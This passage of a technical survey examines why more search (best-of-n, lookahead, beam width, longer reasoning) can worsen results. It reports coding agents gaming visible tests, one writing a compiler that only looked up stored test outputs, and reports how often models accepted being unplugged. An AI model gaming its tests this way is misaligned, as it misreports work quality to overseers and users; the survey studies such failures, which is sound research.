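| Draws | 1 | 3 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
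| Accuracy | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.99 |

All three conditions hold, yet the curve rises, falls and rises again.

Gui and colleagues prove a version that does hold, in which the best-of-n curve turns no more often than Q does. It can turn less often, because best-of-n can smooth away a turn in Q. The proof substitutes u = e^(−t), which converts the gain from one more draw into a Laplace transform, and then applies a form of Descartes' rule of signs. The conclusion of Khalaf and colleagues is therefore correct whenever Q turns at most once. That seems a reasonable first guess for many scorers, but it is still an assumption.

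With that assumption, four shapes are possible. Khalaf and colleagues call them monotonic improvement, reward hacking (a rise and then a fall), reward grokking (a fall and then a rise) and immediate decline. They also offer a shortcut for telling the shapes apart, based on whether the true reward rises or falls at the lowest and highest scores. The shortcut is also unreliable, because it misclassifies the 12u²(1−u) example as immediate decline, although two draws give a higher average true reward than one.

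### A contest between two tails

Yano and colleagues explain the same shapes for problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. If a fraction p of answers is correct, n draws contain about np correct answers and n(1−p) incorrect ones. Best-of-n succeeds only if the best-scoring correct answer outscores the best-scoring incorrect one.

With two draws, the scorer matters only when exactly one answer is correct, so the second draw helps exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With many draws, the result depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions, the rare answers with exceptionally high scores. Yano and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest of many random draws, to work out whether the top score goes to a correct or an incorrect answer for most common distributions.

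The Gaussian (bell-curve) case shows how the winner can change. Let correct answers have mean score μc and standard deviation σc, and incorrect answers μw and σw. The highest of n scores from a Gaussian distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). As n grows, the spread σ gets multiplied by an ever larger number, while the mean μ counts only once. A higher mean therefore wins small searches and a larger spread wins large ones. The curve rises and then falls when

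μc > μw and σw > σc,

so that correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more. Accuracy then tends to zero, however good the scorer is at small budgets.

Setting the two expected maxima equal gives the budget at which the incorrect side catches up:

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

For means of 1 and 0 and spreads of 1 and 1.5, n* is e², or about 7.4. If half of single answers are correct, numerical integration gives these accuracies:

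| Draws | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The peak is at five draws rather than seven. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover scale, not the exact best budget. It isn't an exact point of balance either, since the search is still right 64% of the time at seven draws and only drops back to 50% near 64 draws. The approximation √(2 ln n) overstates how far the best of a few draws lies above the mean.

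The formula is also very sensitive to the spreads. If the incorrect answers had a spread of 1.2 instead of 1.5, n* would be about 268,000, and no ordinary experiment would detect the fall.

Gui and colleagues reach a compatible result by looking at the errors in the score. Suppose the score is the true value, which has an upper limit, plus an independent error. If the errors are Gaussian, best-of-n never gets worse as n grows, because huge errors are so rare that an extreme score is still evidence of a high true value. If the errors have a heavy tail, huge errors are more common, and an extreme score eventually stops being evidence of quality, so the outcome drifts back to that of a single random draw.

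The best-scoring candidate can be worse than a random draw if the errors are larger for bad candidates than for good ones, even when all the errors are Gaussian. This is why accuracy in the example with spreads of 1 and 1.5 goes to zero and not back to 0.50. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations with such errors, the scorer ranked candidates with an accuracy of 0.83, but the search results still got worse.

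### The axioms each shape breaks

The table combines the names from Khalaf and colleagues with the phase labels from Yano and colleagues. The limits apply to problems with correct and incorrect answers.

| Shape | Other names | Second draw | Accuracy in the limit | Axioms broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Monotonic improvement, phase iA | Helps | 1 | None |
| Rise-and-fall | Reward hacking, phase iiA | Helps | 0 | Positivity and monotonicity |
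| Fall-and-rise | Reward grokking, phase iB | Hurts | 1 | Positivity and monotonicity |
| Falling | Immediate decline, phase iiB | Hurts | 0 | Positivity |

By the sign lemma, monotonicity fails in the two middle rows because an extra draw helps at some budgets and hurts at others. A scorer that is wrong from the start still gives a curve with an additive scale, though one with negative numbers, while a scorer that starts out right and later goes wrong does not.

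On the fall-and-rise curve, the number of draws is still an additive scale for all budgets past the low point, because more draws always help there and pooling two such budgets gives another budget past the low point.

The phases describe only how a curve starts and where it ends. In the counterexample with two groups of correct answers, accuracy rises at first and tends to 1, so the curve belongs to phase iA. But accuracy falls between three draws and 25, and the curve breaks both axioms. One therefore has to check the middle of a curve as well before assigning it to the first row.

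### How often real scorers produce a fall

In the first of two experiments, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt with a small language model, Pythia-1.4B. They set the true reward equal to the proxy score except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made it decline as the score rose. As expected, the true reward rose and then fell. This confirms the mechanism but can't show how common it is, because they built in that decline.

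The second experiment followed the design of Gao and colleagues. Khalaf and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences as the true reward, and trained much smaller proxies on its choices between pairs of answers. The proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, in some runs with 25% of the labels wrong, and then used to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the true reward rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. With others, it fell from the start, so a single random draw was best.

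Yano and colleagues used real correctness labels. They took 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, and scored them with six reward models. The problems covered school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. For each n, they simulated the selection 1,000 times. Simulations with artificial Gaussian scores reproduced all four phases. With the real scores, accuracy rose and then fell in some settings, and levelled off or kept improving slowly in others.

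Correct answers had the higher mean score on about 89% of problems, and for most of the reward models the scores of incorrect answers varied more. If scores are Gaussian, these two conditions together make accuracy rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. Yano and colleagues take this as possible evidence that the fall is common.

Gui and colleagues found that picking the best-scoring candidate rarely makes the true outcome worse. They tested 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and the few declines they detected were all in code generation. In a separate test, a language model wrote 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics collections, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models were given both question and answer, there was no statistically supported decline in accuracy as the number of answers grew. When one of them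 was given only the answers on the harder collection, accuracy peaked at 4 answers instead of 64, then fell by 6 percentage points by 256 answers.

The two findings are probably compatible. Under the Gaussian condition, the true outcome must fall at some budget, but that budget can be far beyond 32 or even 256 if the spreads are close. Gui and colleagues also average over the prompts in a task, so gains on some problems can hide losses on others.

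Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report the clearest falls in accuracy in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They drew up to 512 answers per problem from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and selected among them with a reward model called OASST. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 draws. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the harder MATH-500, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell with two other reward models.

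In one of their examples, a problem stated that Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah. The top-scoring answer out of 1,000 was long and divided into neat steps, but it halved another person's laundry instead and got the wrong result. Yu and colleagues think reward models can score long-winded answers too highly, and a larger search has more of them to choose from.

### Longer search by coding agents

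Coding agents write and revise programs on their own. Each step usually builds on an earlier version, so the candidates aren't independent and the theorems about best-of-n don't apply directly. But the agents still select programs by an imperfect score, typically the share of automated tests a program passes.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests combined those features as a real user would, without adding any requirements. A program that meets the specification passes both sets, so the gap between the two pass rates measures how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality.

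More search didn't close the typical gap, which stayed above zero throughout the runs. For two of the three agents, Codex and Claude Code, it started smaller and grew in later steps. The largest gaps persisted and often widened. In an earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, agents worked on speeding up 43 pieces of graphics-processor code over 100 steps. The share of tasks that improved on the agents' own speed test exceeded the share that improved in realistic use by 26 percentage points at step 10 and by 58 at step 100.

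The gap between the visible and hidden pass rates can widen without violating positivity. If the visible rate rises from 60% to 95% while the hidden rate rises from 50% to 60%, the gap more than triples, but the program still improves.

The outcome did get worse in one run, where an agent was asked to write a C compiler. It first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it wrote a program that only looked up stored outputs for the visible test programs. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure selected it because its visible score was higher. Zhao and colleagues report that such deliberate exploits are rare, and that more often each feature works alone but not in combination.

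Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none eliminated them. The study used models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, so its exact figures probably don't apply to current agents.

### Remedies that stop before the fall

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer candidates. HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores and looks for the n at which one more draw neither helps nor hurts:

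∫₀¹ r(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where r(u) is the true reward at score rank u. It needs true scores only once, for calibration. But it relies on the claim that the curve turns at most once, and the equation also holds at a low point. In the counterexample, it has solutions near three draws and near 25, while the best results come from hundreds.

Yano and colleagues' early stopping method doesn't need true scores. During the search, it fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other curve is wider, the method estimates n* and stops the search once it has passed n*, but never before 32 draws. On problems where accuracy would have fallen, the method gave better results than the full search and used fewer draws. It didn't improve accuracy on problems where more draws kept helping. When accuracy falls and then rises,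 the higher-scoring group is the incorrect one, and the method may stop before accuracy recovers.

Gui and colleagues choose a cap on one half of the data and check on the other half that it helps, to avoid mistaking noise for a peak. Best-of-n needs some such tuning even when answers are judged by win rate, which is based on pairwise comparisons and is a more favourable measure than average true reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that properly tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate under mild conditions.

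None of these caps changes the curve. Anyone who draws more candidates than the cap allows and selects by the same score still gets the worse result.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer form of selection, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). With λ = 0 the choice is random, and with a large λ it is effectively ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues found that a well-chosen λ keeps the true reward near its peak even with many draws. The true reward then no longer falls, but extra draws improve it little or not at all. If the curve becomes exactly flat, the milder failure of saturation remains.

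### Remedies that change the score

Yu and colleagues instead try to correct the score, with a method they call caution. They train a small network on typical answers to predict what the reward model computes internally. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score. In the laundry example, this moved the wrong answer from first place to 996th.

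On GSM8K, accuracy with caution peaked at 82.6% and fell 1.5 points to 81.1% at 512 draws, although Yu and colleagues write that performance improves steadily with n. Without caution, the drop was 7.7 points. With caution, one variant of the network ended at its peak of 82.2%, but in general caution reduced the drop without eliminating it. With a network trained only on GSM8K answers, accuracy still fell from 12.3% to 10.1% on MATH-500 and from 18.5% to 11.0% on BigBench-Hard.

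On both of these harder sets, choosing the most familiar-looking answer alone worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model's score. On BigBench-Hard, this gave 22.9% at the peak and 22.1% at the end. However, a penalty on unusual answers could also reject correct ones.

Khalaf and colleagues also proposed selection methods that limit the KL divergence from the original model. Yu and colleagues argue that these improve little on ordinary best-of-n, probably because best-of-n already keeps the divergence low. Caution, however, raised both peak and final accuracy. A cap can't raise the peak because it only sets a stopping point on the same curve. Training for caution requires only prompts and the model's own responses, not correct answers, but someone still has to choose the strength of the penalty.

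For coding agents, the corresponding fix is to show them better tests. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, the gap shrank from 35 percentage points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 percentage points on the C compiler. In their earlier study, they had agents review their own progress for signs of gaming the test. When a jump in the score triggered the review, the share of graphics-code tasks with only apparent improvement fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a second set of tasks, which asked for better algorithms, the same review raised that share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

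## When do deeper lookahead and longer reasoning make results worse?

In every case described so far, best-of-n results got worse because the score was faulty. Searches that look ahead in a game or reason in steps can get worse even if every judgment is correct, because they combine many small judgments into one decision, and a larger search can combine them less accurately.

### How looking further ahead can add errors

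A chess program can't search to the end of the game from most positions, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is. It then works backwards, taking the highest estimate on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's. This procedure is called minimax. The search budget is the depth in moves, and concatenating two budgets adds their depths.

Around 1980, Don Beal and Dana Nau independently found that searching deeper can produce worse moves, an effect known as game-tree pathology or lookahead pathology. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, minimax values in Beal's simple model were somewhat less trustworthy than direct estimates. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) describes an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes decisions "more and more random".

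*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) uses a small game tree to show how deeper lookahead can make results worse. A program must choose between move B, which wins against best play, and move C, which loses against it. The opponent has two replies to each move. Both replies to B leave the program winning, while one reply to C leaves it winning and the other leaves it losing. The program's estimate of each position has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of its other estimates.

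If the program evaluates B and C directly, it misjudges each with probability 10%. When the two look equally good, it picks at random, so it chooses correctly 90% of the time, which is one minus the average of the two error rates.

If it looks one move further, it judges B to be winning only if both replies look winning, so it misjudges B with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. It misjudges C only if the losing reply looks winning and the winning reply also looks winning, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. The chance of choosing correctly falls to 1 − (0.19 + 0.09)/2 = 86%.

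The damage comes from B, where both of the opponent's replies lose, so misjudging either one is enough to misjudge the position. Zuckerman and colleagues show that, with two moves to choose from each turn, this is the only kind of position where looking one move further increases the error. If the estimates have error rate e, looking one move further changes it to 1 − (1−e)² there, but to e(1−e) where one move wins and e² where both do. Any game that either side can win must contain positions where every move loses for the player to move, so they expect some local pathology in every interesting game.

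The harm disappears if neighbouring positions are more alike. Suppose both replies to C leave the program losing. The program then misjudges C only if it misjudges both replies, which has a probability of 1%, and its chance of choosing correctly returns to 90%. If the error rate is also lower one move deeper, at 8%, the chance rises to 92%. In the original tree, the same improvement would give only 88.6%, which is still worse than not looking further.

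### Pearl's game

In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) studied a game that Judea Pearl designed to analyse the efficiency of search. The board is a grid of random zeros and ones. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square is left. If it is a one, the player who moved last wins. The program estimates a position's value by counting its ones.

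For comparison, Nau built an "incremental" version, in which nearby positions in the game tree tend to have similar values. The table gives the probability of choosing correctly 14 moves from the end, when one of two moves wins and the other loses.

| Depth | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl's game | 60.1% | 58.0% | 56.2% | 54.2% | 55.2% | 50.1% | 100% |
| Incremental game | 87.7% | 92.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 100% |

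In Pearl's game, looking ahead twelve moves is no better than tossing a coin. Accuracy falls to that level as the search deepens, even though the estimates improve rapidly as the game goes on. A search of depth 1 is right 60% of the time with 14 moves left and 95% of the time with three left. Looking ahead a thirteenth move brings the search close enough to the end of the game to determine the outcome.

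The curve falls and then rises, apart from a small bump at depth 11. One more move of lookahead hurts at most depths but helps enormously at depth 12, so both positivity and monotonicity fail. In the incremental game, every extra move helps until the search settles the outcome, and depth is an additive scale up to that point.

### Why chess programs keep improving

Nau suggested that chess behaves more like the incremental game, because a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. According to Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, Pearl agreed that strong links between neighbouring positions can remove the pathology, but thought the links in chess were too weak, because a player who tries can abruptly spoil almost any position. Pearl's alternative explanation was traps, which are moves that end the game early. When a search reaches a trap, the program can use the actual result instead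 of an estimate.

*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013; first presented in 1985) tested a related idea by running one program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse when the function detected wins only at the bottom of the tree, but the pathology disappeared when the function detected wins at various depths. The two explanations may be related, since Zuckerman and colleagues report that later work treated having enough reliably evaluated positions as a special case of similarity between neighbours.

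Deeper search can also make estimates worse while making decisions better. Zuckerman and colleagues report that Sadikov and his co-authors found this in the chess endgame of king and rook against king. Minimax shifted the estimates of competing positions by similar amounts, which preserved their order, and the choice of move depends only on that order.

Chess remains the standard example of search that keeps helping. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) has an Elo rating of 1,658 when it moves without searching and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points, much less than earlier ones. These diminishing returns break no axiom, since playing strength still rises over the budgets tested and the number of searches can serve as an additive scale there.

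These ratings average over many positions, and search can still hurt in some of them. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found pathological situations in all three games they tested: chess endgames, a modified version of the African board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. Zuckerman and colleagues report that these situations made up 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in the chess endgames and 19.7% in the 8-puzzle. Kalah with enough possible moves per turn was the first real game to show the pathology consistently. Whether positivity holds can therefore depend on whether one ranks depths by their average results or by their results from a single position.

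Neither the 8-puzzle nor finding a route across a map involves an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* describes lookahead pathology as a practical problem in route-finding. Zuckerman and colleagues cite a study that found some degree of it in over 90% of the route-finding problems considered.

Their remedy is to track the probable error of each value and discard the deeper result wherever the direct estimate is more reliable. In the small tree, the program would keep the direct estimate for B and the searched value for C, which raises its chance of choosing correctly to 90.5%. On Pearl's game with a 20% error rate, the method made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax at depth 7. However, the method assumes that errors are independent, but real evaluation functions tend to misjudge related positions together. It must also examine positions that an ordinary program could safely skip.

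### Worse moves from perfect evaluations

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, averages estimates instead of taking maximums and minimums. It adds positions to its tree one at a time, up to a fixed budget, and records the average value found below each move. UCT, the most widely used version, selects moves by their average value plus a bonus that is larger for moves tried less often.

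*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) proved that a larger search budget can lead to worse moves even if the program evaluates every position perfectly. In the paper's artificial games, every position is a win for one side. When the player to move is winning, one move is guaranteed to keep the win, and the critical rate is the probability that each other move loses it.

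In a game with two moves per turn and a critical rate of 1, every winning position has one winning move and one losing move. The rules then fix what share of the positions below each of the program's first moves is good for the program.

| Moves ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the winning move | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Below the losing move | 0% | 50% | 25% | 62.5% | 31.3% | 65.6% |

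The gap halves at every level. If the bonus for untried moves is large enough, UCT explores the tree evenly, and most of the positions it averages are at the deepest levels. The averages for the two moves become too close for UCT to distinguish them. A program that evaluated only the two positions one move ahead would have chosen correctly every time.

The proof requires an extreme bonus, with a weight of at least √(N³/(2 ln N)) for a budget of N positions, or about 330 for a budget of 100. But in experiments, Nguyen and Ramanujan often saw the effect at much smaller weights. They tested each setting on 500 games with budgets from 10 to 100,000, using imperfect estimates modelled on those of a chess engine. At a critical rate of 1, larger budgets led to worse moves whatever the other settings. At 0.9 the effect depended mostly on having many moves per turn and a large bonus, and at 0.5 it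 almost disappeared. UCT had little trouble with Pearl's game, where minimax fails.

In some of these games, UCT chooses well with a tree of about 100 positions and worse with 10,000. Earlier theory guarantees that UCT finds the best move in the limit, so any decline must eventually reverse. A decline followed by a recovery violates monotonicity as well as positivity, although the recovery may require trees too large to search in practice. It is not yet known whether larger trees also lead to worse choices in real games. About 40% to 50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled had a critical rate above 0.9, but the rate varies between positions in chess, whereas it is constant in their games.

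### Wider beams in machine translation

The failure in machine translation is more familiar, because the search maximised a score that differed from translation quality. The neural systems of the 2010s wrote a translation word by word and gave each possible next word a probability. Beam search extends each partial translation by a word, keeps the n most probable results, and repeats. The budget is the width n, and concatenation means widening the beam, because running two separate beams of ten would only produce the same translation twice.

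In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017), widening the beam from 1 to 3 raised BLEU from 20.66 to 21.55, but very large beams did worse. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Koehn and Knowles's *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) likewise found that only narrow beams improved quality. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) named the problem and noted that many researchers saw quality drop beyond widths of 5 or 10.

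Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched until they found the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Every added word lowers a translation's probability, so their program could abandon a partial translation once it was less probable than the best complete one found so far.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned an empty translation |
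|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1 | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model gave an empty translation a higher probability than any other. Longer translations tend to score lower because the model multiplies the probabilities of their words. If it gives each word of a good twenty-word translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.001 ranks higher. A narrow beam discards the empty translation at the first step because many first words are more probable than stopping at once. A wide enough beam keeps it and eventually ranks it first.

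The curve rises and then falls, so it breaks positivity and monotonicity. One common fix was length normalisation, which divides a translation's log probability by its length. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* reports that a better stopping rule added 0.9 BLEU to this method. Stahlberg and Byrne tested normalisation on about half of their sentences. With it, BLEU was 36.3 at beam widths 10 and 30, and 36.4 with exact search. Without it, BLEU was 37.0, 36.7 and 27.2 respectively. Normalisation removed the fall, but its best score was slightly below the plain beam's.

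When Stahlberg and Byrne instead restricted exact search to translations of the same length as the human one, it scored 37.9, higher than any beam search. More thorough search improved results again once it could no longer shorten the translation.

### Longer reasoning in language models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The budget is the length of this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Concatenation lengthens the text.

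Researchers who study length can impose a budget, or they can let the model decide how much to write and compare its shorter and longer attempts. Only an imposed budget tests the effect of adding search. When the model decides, longer attempts can be less accurate even if the extra tokens help, because the model may write more after a bad start. Suppose a model starts well in most attempts, writes 1,000 tokens and is right 95% of the time. In the rest it starts badly, writes 4,000 tokens while trying to recover, and is right 40% of the time. The extra tokens may have raised the success rate of the bad starts from 10% to 40%. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a hypothesis of this kind for why shorter answers are more accurate on average.

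Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, used both designs. In the first, they asked for a given amount of reasoning. In the second, they sorted five answers to each question by length. Some questions were trivial but contained distractions. For example, a prompt might state that someone has an apple and an orange, add irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and ask how many fruits there are. The answer was always two. They also used zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from a list of clues who has which properties.

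| Task | Model | Longer reasoning on request | Longer reasoning by the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 | Falls from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall |
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | DeepSeek R1 | No comparable fall | Falls from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | OpenAI o3 | Stable | Slight fall |
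| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 | Falls from nearly 100% to about 80% | Smaller fall |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | OpenAI o3 | Rises | Rises with one distraction, unclear with more |
| Zebra puzzles | Claude Opus 4 | Rises, falls, then recovers | Falls |

The largest drop, 40 points for DeepSeek R1, appears only where the model chose how long to reason, so it is weak evidence that longer reasoning caused the drop. Claude Opus 4's drops on the counting tasks are smaller but better evidence, because they also appear when the prompt asked for longer reasoning. Even then, the models wrote only modestly more when asked for more, and the prompts included words such as "ultrathink", which could affect the answer in other ways.

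If accuracy on a counting task falls at every step, only positivity fails. On the zebra puzzles, Claude Opus 4's accuracy changes direction twice as the requested budget grows, so monotonicity fails too if those changes aren't noise.

The models' written reasoning suggests how thinking longer made their answers worse. On the counting tasks, they tried to use all the information in the prompt, sometimes found the simple answer, and then went back to the distractions. When predicting students' grades from facts about their lives, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress as its reasoning got longer. Showing it other students' grades largely corrected this. The model seems to have diluted good early evidence with a lot of weaker evidence, as UCT did in the artificial games.

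Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make long reasoning fail. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer, so the results show that the effect exists but give little evidence of how common it is. The models date from 2025, and the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

With more reasoning, different models' answers to the same questions can shift in opposite directions. When Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being unplugged, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 as reasoning increased, but rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI o3.

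*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison of shorter and longer answers on other tasks. Without distractions, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on two others. With misleading material in the prompt, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model. This confirms the pattern, but answer length wasn't fixed in advance, so some of the drop in accuracy could be because answers run longer when an attempt is already going wrong.

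Training can reverse the trend, so that longer reasoning improves accuracy up to a point. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) examined models that answer questions about sound. Before training, longer reasoning made accuracy collapse or fluctuate without clear benefit. After training that rewarded good reasoning steps as well as correct answers, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5%. A version with an added penalty for overthinking peaked at 77.1% with about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

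*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that length itself does not improve reasoning. Extra computation helps when it produces varied, relevant attempts and something reliable judges or combines them. A model can use a thousand extra tokens to lengthen one chain of reasoning, to generate a second chain whose answer is counted in a vote, or to explore several continuations of a half-finished chain. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating these as interchangeable uses of one compute budget, because they fail in different ways. In measurement terms, they are different concatenations, and for the same model and task, one can violate positivity while another satisfies it.

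## Can the ranking itself be what fails?

A fall in an average score is never evidence against weak order. Once each search budget has one number, such as its accuracy on a fixed set of problems, those numbers always rank the budgets from best to worst. A second run of the benchmark may give a different ranking because of random error, but that ranking is also a weak order. So wherever average results got worse with more search, positivity failed, often along with monotonicity, but weak order held.

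The guarantee requires each budget to keep the same average in every comparison. Suppose one team compares 1 draw with 4 on arithmetic, another compares 4 with 16 on programming, and a third compares 16 with 1 on translation. Even though each verdict comes from averages, the three can form a cycle in which 4 beats 1, 16 beats 4, and 1 beats 16. Weak order can also fail when a judge compares results head to head, when there are several criteria and no agreed weights, when verdicts depend on which other options are included, or when the comparison is too coarse to detect small differences.

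### Head-to-head verdicts, several criteria and changing company

Suppose the quality of an answer varies from run to run. One draw gives a quality of 2, 4 or 9, all equally likely. Four draws give 1, 6 or 8, and sixteen give 3, 5 or 7, again with equal chances. All three budgets tie with an average of 5. But if a judge sees one answer from each of two budgets and picks the better one, one draw beats four in five of the nine possible pairings, four beat sixteen in five of nine, and sixteen beat one in five of nine.

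Such cycles don't require chance. *Intransitive Machines* (2018) describes three shafts, each with a large gear, a small gear and an empty place, in a different order on each shaft. When two shafts are joined, their gears meet at only one place, and the shaft with the smaller gear there turns faster. In these pairings, shaft A turns faster than B, B faster than C, and C faster than A.

Ranking by several criteria can also produce a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a formal logic test that recorded models' accuracy, speed and answer length. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. A fixed exchange rate between accuracy, seconds and bytes would remove the cycle by giving each model a single number, but someone has to choose the rate.

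Averaging each model's rank on the three criteria also avoids cycles, but the result then depends on which models are included. On a history test, Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to a list of fifteen models. Llama-2 was less accurate than all of them, but faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so only Claude-3-Opus dropped a place in the speed ranking. As a result, GPT-3.5 moved from below Claude-3-Opus to above it in the overall ranking. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of 57 subjects. The ranking for each list is a weak order, but because the order of two models can change with the list, there is no single ranking for an additive scale to represent.

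### Rankings with a threshold

Suppose one, two and three draws give accuracies of 60.0%, 60.6% and 61.2%, and a benchmark can only detect differences of more than one percentage point. One draw ties with two draws, and two draws tie with three, but three draws beat one. This violates weak order, which requires things that tie with the same thing to tie with each other.

Duncan Luce introduced semiorders in 1956 to describe rankings like this. In a semiorder, each object a has a number u(a), and

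a ≻ b exactly when u(a) > u(b) + δ,

where δ is the threshold of noticeable difference. Clear verdicts still never form a cycle. If a beats b and b beats c, then u(a) exceeds u(c) by more than 2δ, so a also beats c. A larger benchmark lowers δ and can turn some of the ties into verdicts.

Additive measurement is possible even when two objects must differ by more than some threshold to be told apart. *Extensive Measurement Without an Order Relation* (Holman, 1974) gives axioms under which an additive scale follows from judgments of "different" or "indifferent", without any information about which object is greater. The axioms imply Weber's law, meaning that whether two objects are distinguishable depends only on the ratio of their scale values.

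Best-of-n breaks this law if the threshold is a fixed difference in average score. With evenly spread scores, the average top score is n/(n+1). If the threshold is 0.01, twenty draws are noticeably better than ten (0.952 against 0.909), but two hundred are not noticeably better than a hundred (0.995 against 0.990). Beyond 99 draws, no budget is noticeably better than another. The search then looks saturated because the comparison is coarse, although the exact averages keep rising and have an additive scale.

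### Three tasks that produce a cycle

The table gives invented accuracies for three budgets on three tasks.

| Budget | Task A | Task B | Task C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 draw | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 draws | 60% | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 16 draws | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60% |

The draw counts rank 1 > 4 > 16 on task A, 4 > 16 > 1 on task B, and 16 > 1 > 4 on task C. If each task counts as one vote, 1 draw beats 4 on tasks A and C, 4 draws beat 16 on A and B, and 16 draws beat 1 on B and C. This majority ranking is a cycle, so no numerical scale, additive or otherwise, can represent it. The averages tie, and raising the 70% for 16 draws on task C to 73% would put 16 draws first on average without removing the cycle.

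Task A's curve falls, task B's rises and then falls, and task C's falls and then rises. The cycle depends on task C, because C's ranking is the only one of the three that is not single-peaked along the budget axis. Voters' rankings are single-peaked if all the options can be placed in one line so that every voter's ranking declines in both directions from that voter's favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such voters, with no ties, always gives a transitive ranking. For search, the tasks are the voters and the natural line is the budget axis. A task's ranking is single-peaked along it if its curve rises, falls, or rises and then falls.

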